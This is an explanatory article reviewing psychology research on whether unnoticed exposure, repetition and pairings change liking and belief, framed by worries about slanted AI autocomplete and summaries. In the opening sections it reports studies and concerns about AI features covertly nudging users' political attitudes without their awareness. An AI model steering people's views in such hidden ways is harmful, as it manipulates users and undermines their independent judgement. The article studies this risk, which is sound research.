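# Can exposure that people do not notice change their preferences, and does it matter for AI built into everyday interfaces?

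## What would it mean for a preference to change without being noticed?

Suppose someone is writing an email to a neighbour about a proposed cap on rents. Every few words, an AI system in the mail program suggests how the sentence might continue. The writer accepts some suggestions and types past the rest, and ends up liking the rent cap a little less than before. The suggestions may have caused that change, and there are several things about them that the writer may not have noticed.

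Since the 1880s, psychologists have studied whether people respond to things they do not notice. They have flashed images too briefly to see, distracted people from objects in plain view and buried pairings of words and pictures in a stream of other material. AI tools raise the same question outside the laboratory. *Ambient AI influence* is influence from AI features that shape what people see or write while they are doing something else, such as autocomplete, summaries, rankings and passing remarks by an assistant. It can be deliberate, as in *covert persuasion*, where somebody hides an attempt to change a view inside help with another task. *Overt persuasion*, by contrast, argues for a view openly. Ambient influence can also be accidental, if a model has picked up a slant that nobody intended.

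"Autocomplete is everywhere now," the Cornell information scientist Mor Naaman said in a statement quoted by Scientific American, and he thinks it very plausible that someone will build bias into such tools on purpose. Readers can discount an advertisement or an opinion column because they know somebody wants something, but a writer who thinks a suggestion is just a typing aid has no reason to discount it. One popular model can also give the same lean to millions of people, whereas newspapers lean in different directions. Science News Explores' *Sneaky* extends this worry to attitudes on government policies and then to votes. The effect on each person could be tiny and still decide an evenly split vote, since moving one voter in a hundred from one side to the other turns 50–50 into 51–49. This argument doesn't require the suggestions to be invisible, which makes a large difference to which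 psychological experiments are relevant to it.

### Four ways of not noticing

| What is missing | What the person fails to do | In the email example |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus awareness | Consciously perceive the thing | A word flashes on the screen too briefly to see |
| Attention | Process the thing in preference to others | A suggestion sits in view while the writer is thinking about how to end the sentence |
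| Contingency awareness | Notice that two things regularly appear together | The writer reads each suggestion, but misses that the ones about rent caps nearly always mention costs |
| Influence awareness | Recognise that something seen or read has changed one's view | The writer knows the suggestions were critical and thinks they had no effect |

Laboratories can produce each of these separately. In *Exposure Is Not Enough* (2013), de Zilva, Vu and colleagues removed stimulus awareness by giving students red and green glasses and showing a different picture to each eye. One eye received a meaningless outline for a second while the other received rapidly flashing patterns of coloured squares. The flashing patterns usually dominate, so the student does not consciously perceive the outline, which makes it *subliminal*. Subliminal presentation is of little use in ordinary AI features, because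 users cannot accept a suggestion they cannot see.

A person can also see something without attending to it. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line appeared off to the side and stayed on screen as long as the cross did. Anyone looking out for the line could easily see it, but 28.6% of participants said they had noticed nothing unusual. Similarly, someone looking for a link further down a page of search results may not notice the AI-written summary at the top.

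Contingency awareness means noticing that things go together, which people can fail to do even when they see each thing clearly. In the surveillance task, for instance, people watch for target images while one cartoon character keeps appearing with pleasant words and another with unpleasant ones. A biased AI system produces the same kind of pattern. In one experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged 300 times whether a set of twelve faces looked more sad or more happy, and each time saw a biased AI system's answer. They switched their answer on about a third of the trials where the system disagreed with them, and their judgements became more biased as the trials went on. The system's bias exists only across many answers, so a person can read every answer and still miss it.

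The classic case for influence awareness is a study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, which Newell and Shanks (2014) re-examine in *Unconscious influences on decision making*. People chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They tended to pick the pair furthest to the right, said they chose it for its quality, and denied that position had affected their choice. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2025) report an AI counterpart in *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. Slanted autocomplete suggestions moved writers' attitudes, and most of the writers recognised neither the slant nor its effect on them.

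Chartrand (2005), in *The Role of Conscious Awareness in Consumer Behavior*, divides awareness differently, separating awareness of the trigger, of the mental process and of its outcome. Newell and Shanks mark five points between an event and a judgement at which awareness might fail. They observe that a person who is unaware of a cue must also be unaware of using it. But a person can be aware of a cue without being aware of using it, which popular discussion tends to overlook. In *Studying unconscious processing*, Stockart, Schreiber and colleagues (2025), a group of 32 researchers who tried to agree on methods, reserve "unconscious processing" for stimuli that people do not consciously perceive. They treat cases where people see the stimulus but miss its effect as a separate subject. So if invisible outlines leave liking unchanged, that is weak evidence about visible sentences whose slant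 goes unrecognised. Equally, the autocomplete result does not support claims that subliminal advertising works.

### Choices, likings, attitudes and values

"Preference" is as loose a word as "unnoticed". At its narrowest, it can mean a momentary choice, such as taking the right-hand pair of stockings or pressing a key to accept a suggested sentence. Such a choice can change without any lasting change in the person. A writer may accept a suggested sentence about rent caps because it saves typing, and still have the same opinion of them as before.

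Coming to like a new object goes a little further, since the person now evaluates something differently. Experimenters favour meaningless outlines and unfamiliar cartoon characters because participants have no opinion of them yet. This makes a small effect easier to detect, but it also makes the result a poor guide to subjects people already have opinions about.

Kurdi, Hussey and colleagues (2022), in *Unaware Attitude Formation in the Surveillance Task?*, use the standard definition of an attitude, a tendency to evaluate an entity with some degree of favour or disfavour. By that definition, liking a cartoon character and supporting a policy are both attitudes. But a person's attitude to a policy also rests on beliefs about what it would do, arguments they remember, and loyalty to a party or to friends. An influence strong enough to change a judgement between two unfamiliar shapes may be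 far too weak to change an attitude with that much support. Or influence on policy attitudes may work differently, for example by supplying an argument the person had not thought of, which a meaningless shape cannot do.

A value is broader again. It is a general standard, such as fairness or personal freedom, that someone uses to judge many policies and people. Suppose the letter-writer cares about poorer tenants, reads that rent caps reduce the number of flats to let, and turns against the cap. An unchanged value has led to a change in attitude. To show that a value had changed, a researcher would need to find that answers had shifted across several issues that share it, and that the shift was still there weeks or months later. Many small changes of attitude might add up to a change of value, which is the more alarming version of the worry about AI. That hypothesis needs its own evidence,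 which a survey taken straight after a writing task cannot provide.

### Effect size, power and replication

Much of the dispute in this field is about small effects. Suppose one group has been shown some shapes before and another has not. Both rate the shapes on a seven-point scale, and their averages are 4.3 and 4.0. If individual ratings have a standard deviation (their typical spread around the average) of 1.5, the *effect size* d is the difference between the averages divided by that spread, or 0.3 / 1.5 = 0.2. Researchers usually call 0.2 small. If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who had been shown the shapes before will give the higher rating about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

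De Zilva and colleagues obtained d = 0.17 for outlines that students had seen repeatedly and d = 0.02 for outlines hidden from awareness. Only the first result was *statistically significant*, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. When the team compared the two conditions directly, in the 544 students with usable data for both, they found no reliable difference between the two effects, so the results do not establish that awareness mattered.

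So even 544 people can be too few. *Statistical power* is the probability that a study will find a significant effect of a given size if the effect is real. With a true effect of 0.2 and 50 people in each of two groups, power is about 17%, so about five in six such studies will miss the effect. Raising power to the usual 80% takes nearly 400 people per group.

Low power is most damaging when combined with *publication bias*, the tendency of positive results to be published more often than null ones. If a hundred teams each run the study with 50 people per group, about 17 will get a significant result. A measured effect must be roughly 0.4 or more to be significant in a study of that size, so if journals publish only those 17 results, every published effect will be at least about twice the true one. Even if the true effect were zero, two or three teams would find a significant effect in the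 direction they had hoped for. A review by Gandhi and colleagues, summarised in *Artificial Intelligence Is Stereotypically Linked More with Socially Dominant Groups*, suggests that publication bias does inflate effects in psychology. Typical published effects are correlations of 0.13 to 0.19, but with the bias removed they may be no larger than 0.10, which corresponds to a d of about 0.2.

A *preregistered replication* repeats an earlier study with methods and analysis that the researchers fixed in public before seeing any data. This removes another source of false positives, the freedom to choose an analysis after seeing the results. In research on awareness, a central step is deciding which participants to exclude. A researcher who can choose among four exclusion rules afterwards has four chances to get a false positive. If the four analyses were independent and each had a 5% false-positive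 rate, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. In practice the analyses overlap, so the chance is lower than that but still above 5%.

### Why unawareness is hard to prove

To show influence without awareness, an experimenter must show both the influence and the absence of awareness. The second is much harder. Newell and Shanks set four conditions for a test of awareness. It should be reliable, cover what actually drove the behaviour, take place during the event or as soon after it as possible, and give people the same cues they had at the time. Many well-known studies fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

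The most common flaw in tests of awareness is their timing. Researchers have usually asked at the end of an experiment whether participants recognise the images or noticed anything odd. De Zilva and colleagues point out that this tests long-term memory directly, but awareness at the moment of exposure only indirectly. They instead asked after every exposure whether the student had seen an outline. Kurdi and colleagues add that participants may answer "no" at the end of a session because they did not think a regular pairing counted as "out of the ordinary", or because they wanted to go home.

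The stockings study has a different fault. People tend to look along a row from left to right and compare each item with the one before. Someone who prefers the latest pair unless it seems worse than the last will end up with the right-hand one, and can truthfully say they chose on quality. Newell and Shanks compare this to choosing the flat one saw on Thursday after viewing others earlier in the week, which nobody would call an unconscious influence of Thursdays. Their objection also applies to AI. A writer who says "I changed my mind because rent caps reduce supply" may be right about the immediate cause and unaware only of why that argument kept appearing on the screen instead of its rival. The writer has then missed something important about what they were shown, but still understands their own reasoning.

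Insensitive questions are a further problem because they label some people as unaware who did notice something. In the experiment with the cross, Nartker and colleagues told the 28.6% who denied noticing anything that there had been a line, and asked which side it was on. They answered correctly 63.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On the simplest reading, about 27% of them knew the answer and the rest guessed. In a later, larger experiment, the team also included people who had been shown nothing extra, and confirmed that participants lean towards "no" when in doubt. Across five preregistered experiments with more than 25,000 people, groups who denied noticing an object could still report some of its features better than chance.

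One reply is that the correct guesses may have come from unconscious perception, in which case the people who said "no" were right. Stockart and colleagues accept that either reading could be correct and that there is currently no method for deciding between them. They recommend recording both what people report and how well they guess. Phillips, in *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science*, doubts that this will end the argument, because the disagreement is about what should count as awareness.

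Low power is also a problem in tests of awareness, because a weak study's failure to detect an effect gives researchers the result they were hoping for, whereas it would disappoint them if they were looking for an influence. Shanks (2016), in *Regressive research*, describes an analysis of 67 experiments on a task in which people learn, supposedly without knowing it, to use display layouts that repeat. None of the awareness tests was significant. Pooled, they showed a small but clear awareness effect of d = 0.16. The tests' average power was about 0.2, so a typical one would have missed real awareness four times in five.

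Many researchers therefore test everyone for awareness, keep only those who score at or below chance, and check whether the influence persists in this group. Shanks's main argument is that this seemingly safer procedure misleads for a purely statistical reason called *regression to the mean*.

Take a test with two possible answers, so that guessing gives 50%. The group as a whole averages 60%. The test has a reliability of 0.4, which means that 40% of the variation in scores comes from real differences between people and 60% from noise. A researcher picks out the people who scored 48% and calls them unaware. The best estimate of their true accuracy is

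group average + reliability × (their score − group average)
= 60 + 0.4 × (48 − 60)
= 55.2%.

Most of their shortfall was bad luck. If they took the test again, they would average about 55%, which is still above chance, though by roughly half as much as the whole group. Any influence found among these "unaware" people may therefore come from what they did perceive. In the extreme case, which Shanks also describes, the awareness test is no more reliable than a coin toss. With zero reliability, the formula gives 60%, and the selected people are a random sample of the whole group.

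Shanks backs this up with a simulation of 200 people. Each has a single quantity of conscious knowledge, S, that feeds two measurements:

performance = 100 × S + noise
awareness score = 0.3 × S + noise.

The awareness score contains enough noise to obscure most of the signal. The model is built without any unconscious process, and a person with no knowledge would show no effect on performance. Yet when Shanks keeps only the simulated people with awareness scores of zero or below, their average performance is 64, compared with 101 for the full sample. A researcher who found these figures in real data would probably report a sizeable unconscious effect.

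Shanks shows that a sample containing some truly unaware people would produce the same pattern, so the pattern neither proves nor rules out unconscious influence. In 2021, Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin disputed the scope of the criticism, and *The Pervasive Problem of Post Hoc Data Selection* is a reply to them. Stockart and colleagues, who include Shanks and Goldstein, say it is essential for any such study to explain why misclassified people do not account for its result. Several statistical corrections exist, but the group considered them too new to recommend one.

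The problem is worse when the tests are noisier, and some are very noisy. Kurdi and colleagues compared four rules for deciding who had noticed the pairings in a large surveillance-task experiment. Depending on the rule, between 7.6% and 47.9% of the same participants counted as aware. For nearly half of the participants, the rules disagreed in ways that a difference in strictness can't explain. If strictness were the only difference, some of the spread would be harmless, because anyone who counted as aware under the strictest rule would also count as aware under the easier ones.

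Studies of AI influence have the same difficulties when they rely on asking people afterwards whether the tool affected them. But if an experimenter randomly assigns people to use a slanted assistant or no assistant, and compares everyone in the two groups, a difference in attitudes is good evidence of influence, whether or not anyone noticed it. The awareness test is needed only to support the claim that the assistant influenced people who did not recognise its influence.

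## Do people come to like things they were shown but did not notice?

The *mere exposure effect* is the tendency to like something more because of repeated exposure to it, without any reward or argument. If this happens even when people do not notice the exposures, an interface could make someone like a brand or a politician more by showing the name often.

The psychologist Robert Zajonc introduced the mere exposure effect in 1968. He defined mere exposure as "a condition making the stimulus accessible to the individual's perception" (quoted in Kirby, 2014, *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli*) and proposed that it is enough by itself to improve attitudes. In his experiments, people preferred the foreign words, nonsense words, Chinese characters and photographs they had encountered more often, according to Skeptric's *mere exposure*. He also used correlations,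 including one between how common a word is and how favourably people rate it (Simply Psychology, *Mere Exposure Effect*). That correlation is weak support, since people may talk more about things they already like. Zajonc at first offered no theory of why repetition should work, and Kirby suspects that this helped the idea spread because rival theorists had nothing to attack.

### Octagons shown for a thousandth of a second

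The claim about awareness dates from Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc (1980), in *Affective Discrimination of Stimuli that cannot be Recognized*. In pilot work, they shortened and dimmed the exposures to one-millisecond flashes seen through dark filters, at which point people could no longer recognise the shapes afterwards. They then showed 24 new participants ten irregular black octagons, five times each. Afterwards, the participants saw ten pairs of octagons, one old and one new, for one second per pair. For each pair, they said which octagon they liked better and which they had seen before.

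Participants picked the old octagon as the familiar one 48% of the time, which is no better than guessing, but as the one they liked 60% of the time. Confidence made no difference to recognition, and even people who were "sure" they recognised an octagon were right 45% of the time. When people chose which octagon they liked, those who called their choice a guess were at chance (48%), while those who were half-sure chose the old octagon 63% of the time and those who were sure chose it 60% of the time.

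The 48% recognition score is based on 240 choices, ten from each of 24 people. Its margin of error is about six percentage points either way, so a little real recognition could have gone undetected. The published test figure for the liking result matches the one you get by treating all 240 choices as independent. Because they came from only 24 people, the result may look stronger than it is.

Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc also told participants to pay close attention to the flashes and to acknowledge each one aloud. They were therefore attending to the place where the shapes appeared, even though they were unaware of the shapes. But someone who ignores a sidebar is not attending to it, even though it is visible.

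### Why repetition might work

One explanation is *fluency*, the ease with which the mind processes something. A shape is easier to process the second time. People sense this ease without knowing where it comes from, and when asked how much they like the shape, they take the ease as a sign that they like it. The same ease should make them rate the shape as brighter if asked how bright it is, and as darker if asked how dark it is. If they realise that they have seen the shape before, they should attribute the ease to that and discount it. The effect should therefore be stronger in people who do not know about the exposure. De Zilva and colleagues describe some support for this from Robert Bornstein and Paul D'Agostino, who found a weaker effect in people told that every test item was familiar and a stronger effect in people told that every item was new.

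A variant of this theory drops the mistake. Easy processing is pleasant in itself, on this view, and the pleasant feeling raises the rating.

Zajonc preferred to explain the effect as learning that nothing bad follows exposure. On this account, people and animals are slightly wary of anything new, and each harmless encounter makes them less so. His later review, *Mere Exposure*, treats this as a form of conditioning in which the absence of anything unpleasant acts as the reward. In it, he rejects fluency as an explanation and describes liking that spread from the repeated items to similar new ones and even to quite different ones. A general reduction in wariness could produce that spread, but practice at processing one octagon should not make an unrelated picture easier to process.

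*Mere Exposure Effects on Implicit Stimulus Evaluation*, a more recent paper by Van Dessel, Mertens and colleagues, considers a third possibility, that people infer, perhaps quickly and with little effort, that something is probably fine because it comes up a lot. The same group had earlier found that just telling people a word would appear often could change their automatic reactions to it. If exposure changes preferences mainly through this kind of inference, people need some idea of how often the thing appeared, so exposures they don't notice should have little effect.

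### Is the effect stronger when people are unaware?

For a long time the answer seemed to be yes. In 1989 Bornstein published a *meta-analysis*, a statistical combination of many studies, covering two decades of research. It found that exposure increased liking more when people had not consciously perceived what they were shown. He and D'Agostino then tested this directly by showing some items for 5 milliseconds and others for 500, up to twenty times each. Liking rose with repetition for both, but more for the 5-millisecond items, even though people could not recognise them afterwards.

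De Zilva and colleagues point out that, in that comparison, the items people noticed also stayed on screen a hundred times longer than the items they didn't. The longer exposure may have bored people. Bornstein's own meta-analysis found stronger effects for exposures under one second than for longer ones. If that trend continues down to a few milliseconds, duration could account for the whole difference.

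Other researchers could not find an effect of unnoticed exposure on liking. Fox and Burns ran three experiments for *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold* and found no increase in liking for items that people did not recognise. In 2007 Ben Newell and David Shanks compared exposures of 40 and 400 milliseconds, also in three experiments. Liking rose only for the items shown longest and most often, which were also the ones people recognised best. Kirby thinks there may be a larger number of failures like these that researchers never published.

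Positive results still appear, usually from small samples. In *Pupil Response and the Subliminal Mere Exposure Effect*, Yoshimoto, Imai and colleagues (2014) flashed Bengali characters and line drawings for about 8 milliseconds, then covered them with visual noise. Their 13 participants preferred the old items 58% and 57% of the time, and a separate test found that they could not detect the flashes. This is close to the 1980 result. But Van Dessel and colleagues re-examined three earlier papers which reported that hidden exposure changed people's automatic evaluations. For each result, they calculated a *Bayes factor*, which is how many times more probable the data are if there is an effect than if there is none. Only one was above 3, the usual threshold for more than anecdotal evidence, and it was about 28. There is therefore some evidence that hidden exposure has an effect, but overall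 it is weak.

In a conference study, *Examining the Processes Underlying Accurate Prediction of Implicit Attitudes*, Andreychik and Bayha (2025) subliminally showed a new item 30 times to some of their 204 participants and did not show it to the rest. Only those who had been shown the item could accurately predict their own automatic reaction to it. If this result holds up, people can sense how they feel about something they never noticed.

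### Hiding a picture for a full second

De Zilva and colleagues removed the difference in duration with *continuous flash suppression*, the technique with red and green glasses. Squares flashing in one eye can keep a still picture in the other eye out of awareness for close to a minute. To make a picture visible, the researchers also added it to the flashing pattern, so both eyes received it and the squares could not suppress it. They could then show hidden and visible pictures for exactly one second each, with the same flashing squares around them.

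They tested 1,005 psychology students during tutorials. Each student was assigned 16 meaningless outlines, eight hidden and eight visible. In each set of eight, two outlines never appeared, two appeared once, two appeared ten times and two appeared twenty times. After every exposure, the student pressed a key to say whether they had seen an outline. The team excluded 73 students who too often reported seeing an outline on trials that had none. They also dropped any hidden outline that a student had seen even once and any visible outline that a student had missed at least once. This left 597 students with a complete set of hidden outlines and 842 with a complete set of visible ones.

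The change in ratings from no exposures to twenty had a d of 0.17 for the visible outlines, as already mentioned, and 0.02 for the hidden ones, with no significant difference between the two. Most other studies of this effect use *dz*, which is the average change within a person divided by the standard deviation of those changes. De Zilva's d values are about twice as large as the equivalent dz, so the visible effect was about 0.08 in dz and the hidden effect was about 0.01, with a margin of error of 0.08 either way. A hidden effect as large as the visible one is only just consistent with the data.

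The team suspected that the outlines were too hard to tell apart, so they repeated the experiment using photographs of faces, with 240 other students. The visible effect was large (d = 0.86) and the hidden effect was still close to zero (d = 0.06). Among the only 65 students with complete data for both kinds of face, the effects were 0.67 and 0.09, and this time the difference was statistically significant. With so few people, the hidden estimate is imprecise and a modest hidden effect remains possible, but an effect that grows stronger without awareness looks much less likely.

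The key-presses also showed that 36% of students saw at least one supposedly hidden picture in the experiment with outlines, and 64% did in the one with faces. De Zilva and colleagues say that the usual method, a recognition test at the end, would not have excluded any of these people. Students also gave somewhat higher ratings to faces that reached awareness more often (a correlation of 0.14). If an earlier study counted everyone as unaware, a few such glimpses could have produced a small effect that looked unconscious.

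A reasonable objection is that continuous flash suppression may block more of the brain's processing than a very brief flash does, and researchers disagree about how much gets through. If the brain processed little more than the edges and colours of a hidden face, repeated exposure could hardly have made the face familiar. De Zilva and colleagues accept that the effect might still occur with a weaker form of hiding.

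### Things in plain view that people ignore

Experiments on attention are closer to everyday screen use than those on invisible shapes.

Yagi and Inoue (2018), in *The Contribution of Attention to the Mere Exposure Effect*, describe an earlier experiment in which people saw overlapping red and green polygons and had to attend to one colour. Repetition later raised liking only for shapes in the attended colour. Yagi and Inoue then showed Japanese participants eight of 16 real cosmetics advertisements from China and Korea, eight times each, for half a second at a time. Each advertisement had a woman's picture on one side and the product on the other. Different groups then rated different parts of the advertisements.

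| What people rated | Instruction during exposure | People analysed | Effect of repetition (dz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole advertisement | Look at the advertisement | 24 | 0.48 |
| Model only | Look at the advertisement | 38 | 0.57 |
| Product only | Look at the advertisement | 36 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Product only | Direct attention to the product | 30 | 0.68 |

In an advertisement, those eight showings would have made people like the model. The product gained only when the researchers warned people that faces capture attention and told them to concentrate on the product. The groups were small, and with 36 people the result doesn't rule out a true effect of 0.4 for the ignored product. But the difference between the two product groups was significant. One weakness is that the instruction may have done more than direct people's eyes, since it also told them that the product was what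 mattered.

Ignoring something may even make people like it less, an effect psychologists call *distractor devaluation*. In a typical experiment, people search for one picture among several, and later rate the pictures they had to ignore lower than pictures they have never seen. This is the opposite of the effect Zajonc described.

A well-known study of web banners provides contrary evidence. In *An Examination of Different Explanations for the Mere Exposure Effect*, Fang, Singh and Ahluwalia (2007) asked students to read a five-page article about online education carefully, because questions would follow. Banners rotated above the text, each appearing for five seconds. One of them, for an unknown camera brand called Pretec, appeared 0, 5 or 20 times. On a nine-point scale of positive reactions, the banner scored 3.91 with no exposures, 4.73 after five and 5.11 after twenty. Repetition did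 not change negative reactions. Students exposed to the banner also identified the brand sooner when the picture emerged gradually from visual noise, so the exposures had left some trace.

The rise from 3.91 to 5.11 is about 0.6 standard deviations, which is large for this field, and it comes from groups of about 35 people. Fang and colleagues report that students could not recognise the banner afterwards, but the evidence for this is limited because each student answered only one two-choice recognition question. Of the 72 students with 20 exposures, about 57% chose correctly. That result is consistent with all of them guessing, but also with roughly a third of them recognising the banner.

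In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues used the same article to compare the theories of fluency. Another 304 students wore headphones that played soft meditation music. Before the ratings, the researchers told one group that the music might make things come to mind more easily, another that it might affect their feelings, and a third only that it might influence their judgements. They asked each of these groups to ignore that influence, and gave a fourth group no warning. Five exposures raised ratings by 1.17 points with no warning and by 1.01 with the vague one, but either specific warning eliminated the effect. General caution was therefore not enough, and people corrected their ratings only when they were told what to discount. If people relied on only ease or only feelings, the warning about the other should have made no difference. Fang and colleagues conclude that people use both,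 with a mild pleasant feeling affecting how they interpret the ease.

Duff (2009), in *The Eye of the Beholder*, argues that whether people come to like an ignored advertisement more or less depends on what they are trying to do. In two studies, people who were browsing freely came to like the advertisements they were exposed to, whereas people pursuing a goal came to like them less. In either case, people still process the advertisements they ignore. Duff cites eye-tracking research in which people rarely looked directly at banners during a search, but the banners slowed the search by about 6.5% compared with plain grey boxes.

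Fang's result does not fit this account well, because the students had the goal of learning the article for the questions. A possible explanation is that readers do not need to reject a banner above the text, whereas people searching a crowded page have to consider and dismiss each item. None of these studies tested that directly. If it is correct, it would matter for AI writing tools, because typing past unwanted suggestions is much more like dismissing distractors than like reading under a banner.

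*Memory enhances the Mere Exposure Effect* (Stafford and Grimes, 2012) describes the most lifelike experiment, which put logos for products that had never been launched on the lecture slides of an introductory psychology course. Weeks later, more than 200 students compared them with logos they had not seen. Stafford (2012) reports that students preferred the logos from the slides even when they did not recognise them, which supports the idea that exposure can affect preferences without memory. The preference was stronger for logos they did recognise, the opposite of what the discounting theory predicts.

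Kirby's own experiments also suggest this. Students had to remember four letters and watch for them, while four other letters appeared that they did not need to remember. Afterwards they found the remembered letters more attractive (d = 0.34 when asked directly), and the difference was larger with abstract images (d = 0.91). Exposure alone cannot explain the difference, because both sets appeared equally often. The comparison does not show whether students came to like the remembered items more or the others less, an effect called distractor devaluation. Either way, what they did with the items mattered more than exposure alone.

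### How much liking can repetition add?

The largest of these studies, by Van Dessel and colleagues, found the smallest effects. The researchers recruited 3,623 visitors to a research website and told them to pay close attention while invented words or unfamiliar food brands appeared in plain view for a second each. Repetition raised stated liking by a dz of 0.07 for words and 0.05 for brands, or about a tenth of a point on a nine-point scale. Leaving ties aside, a dz of 0.07 means that about 53 people in 100 would rate the more frequent word higher, compared with 50 if repetition had no effect.

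The effect on stated liking was reliable only among people who correctly remembered which item had appeared more often. As in the experiment with outlines, this does not show that memory is necessary, because Van Dessel and colleagues found no significant difference in stated liking when they compared the memory groups directly. They did find a difference when they combined stated liking with two tests of automatic reactions. The results suggest that memory plays a role, but how large a role remains uncertain.

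Repeated exposure does not always make people like faces more, even when the faces are in plain view. Chow, Rhodes and colleagues (2022) ran four online experiments with younger and older adults and found no increase in liking for repeated faces in either age group. Their Bayesian analysis favoured the absence of an effect, which is stronger evidence than failing to find one. The Psychologist reports that the result stayed the same after the team excluded people who had done badly at identifying the gender of the faces, which makes inattention a less likely explanation. The ratings were also sensitive enough to show that both age groups preferred younger faces. Students in De Zilva's study had shown a large effect for visible faces, so something in the procedure or setting must matter, but nobody has yet established what.

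The effect also has a ceiling. Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, collected 268 curves from 81 articles, each tracing how ratings such as liking changed with the number of exposures. On average the curve was an upside-down U, with liking rising at first and later falling. The simplest equation with that shape is

change in liking = b × n − c × n²

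where n is the number of exposures, b sets how fast liking rises at the start and c how quickly further exposures lose their value. The peak comes at n = b / 2c. With made-up values of b = 0.04 and c = 0.001, liking peaks after 20 exposures at 0.4 points above where it started, and after 40 it is back at the beginning. The real turning point varies with the material, and a curve of this kind necessarily falls as fast as it rose, which real liking need not do.

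So one cannot estimate the effect of a year of exposure by multiplying the gain from five exposures by a thousand. A slogan that appears in every document will probably bore or annoy people long before they come to like it. Montoya and colleagues found the curve for pictures and other visual material but not for sounds, and they concluded that no existing theory explains the pattern well. Because the curve came from repeating the same thing, it provides little evidence about a system that expresses one opinion in a thousand different sentences, where the wording that might grow tiresome never repeats.

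### Repetition and belief

People also tend to judge a statement truer if they have encountered it before, which is called the *illusory truth effect*. The usual explanation is again fluency, except that people mistake ease of processing for truth rather than for liking.

Sasaki, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *The evasive truth*, tested whether hidden repetition could make statements seem truer. The journal accepted their plan before they collected any data. They showed 72 people topic words, flashing each word ten times for 30 milliseconds at a time. For half the group, a row of Xs came immediately before and after the word to hide it, while for the other half a short gap between the Xs and the word made it easy to see. Everyone then rated the truth of 40 statements such as "The most toxic jellyfish in the world is...", half of them about the topics they had been shown. Repetition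 did not change how true the statements seemed in either group. Because even the visible words had no effect, the experiment cannot show that people must notice repetition for it to make statements seem truer.

In any case, the study was not a good test of hidden exposure, because the Xs did not hide the topics well. In a preliminary experiment, Sasaki and colleagues tested whether 260 other people could recognise the topics afterwards. Those in the "hidden" condition did well enough that, assuming no bias towards answering yes or no, they would have been right about 79% of the time.

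The evidence is far better for statements that people can read. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*. They found clear signs of publication bias, and after they corrected for it, the effect was g = 0.37 (g is closely related to d). That is several times larger than the effects on liking in Van Dessel's experiments, although the designs and measures differ too much for an exact comparison.

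The effect depended on what people did when they first saw the statement. It was 0.47 when they simply read it and 0.42 when they did a task unrelated to its truth, such as rating how interesting it was. When they had to judge whether it was true, the effect fell to 0.10 and was not distinguishable from zero. Checking whether a suggested sentence fits a paragraph is also a task unrelated to its truth. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference, much like the vague warning about music. Corrections that told people a particular statement was false reduced the effect, and on average cues of this kind reversed it.

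Repeating the gist in new words increased credibility at least as much as repeating the exact sentence, though only 16 of the 366 results concern this. So rewording does not seem to reduce credibility, and it might avoid the boredom in Montoya's curve. The effect was smaller for news headlines (0.17) than for ordinary statements (0.41), perhaps because people are more careful with news, or because researchers chose less ambiguous headlines. The effect was 0.25 when researchers waited more than a week before questioning people.

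Nearly all of this research gives each person both repeated and new statements, so it shows that people trust a familiar statement more than an unfamiliar one beside it. Testing whether repetition raises belief without that comparison requires giving some people only repeated statements and others only new ones. Ye and colleagues found just five results of that kind. The average effect across the five was 0.17, with a margin of error that included both no effect and an effect larger than the overall average.

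## Can a pairing that nobody notices change what people like?

Repeating a brand name on its own adds little to how much people like it, but advertisers usually show the brand next to something appealing, such as a beach or a puppy, and hope that some of the appeal carries over. *Evaluative conditioning* is a change in how much people like a neutral thing after they have encountered it together with pleasant or unpleasant things. An AI model could produce such pairings without anyone planning them, for example if it tended to mention one politician in sentences about scandals and another in sentences about reforms. A reader who did not notice this pattern would lack *contingency awareness*.

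Early experimenters believed that pairings would influence even people who didn't notice them. Olson and Fazio (2001), in *Implicit Attitude Formation Through Classical Conditioning*, trace the idea to a 1938 study by Razran, in which people agreed more with political slogans read to them if they were also given a free meal. In 1958 Staats and Staats showed people the words "Swedish" and "Dutch" while reading out pleasant words with one and unpleasant words with the other. People later rated the nation paired with pleasant words more favourably, apparently without having noticed the pattern. But in 1969 Page questioned participants more closely and found the effect only in those who had guessed what the experiment was about. They may have given the answer they thought the experimenter wanted, which psychologists call a *demand effect*.

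Few researchers now doubt that pairings change ratings. In *Evaluative conditioning in humans*, Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues (2010) combined 214 studies and found an average effect of d = 0.52, with a margin of error of about 0.06, which psychologists usually call medium-sized. The effect was stronger when people were highly aware of what had been paired with what, and when they could consciously see the paired things. In *Evaluative conditioning and conscious knowledge of contingencies*, Bar-Anan, De Houwer and Nosek ran two studies with 1,161 people and likewise found that liking changed more in people who remembered the pairings more accurately and confidently.

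These are correlations, and the causation could run the other way. Someone who has come to like a cartoon character may guess, because they like it, that it appeared with nice pictures. The researcher then records this correct guess as a memory.

### What each theory predicts

Theorists care about awareness because their explanations of the effect disagree about whether it is necessary.

| Account | How a pairing changes liking | What happens if nobody notices the pairing |
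|---|---|---|
| Associative and dual-process | Seeing two things together creates a link between them in memory | Liking can still change |
| Implicit misattribution | A puppy causes a pleasant feeling, and people mistake the brand for its source | Liking changes, perhaps more than if they had noticed |
| Propositional | People infer a relation, such as "this brand goes with nice things", and draw a conclusion from it | Liking does not change |
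| Memory-based | People recall what the brand appeared with and use that when they judge it | Liking does not change |

Dual-process theorists believe that people learn both by forming links automatically and by reasoning, and that awareness matters only for the reasoning. March, Olson and Fazio, in *The Implicit Misattribution Model of Evaluative Conditioning*, likewise accept that several mechanisms can change liking, and they present misattribution as one of those that involve less thought. In misattribution, as in the fluency explanation of mere exposure, people mistake the source of a feeling.

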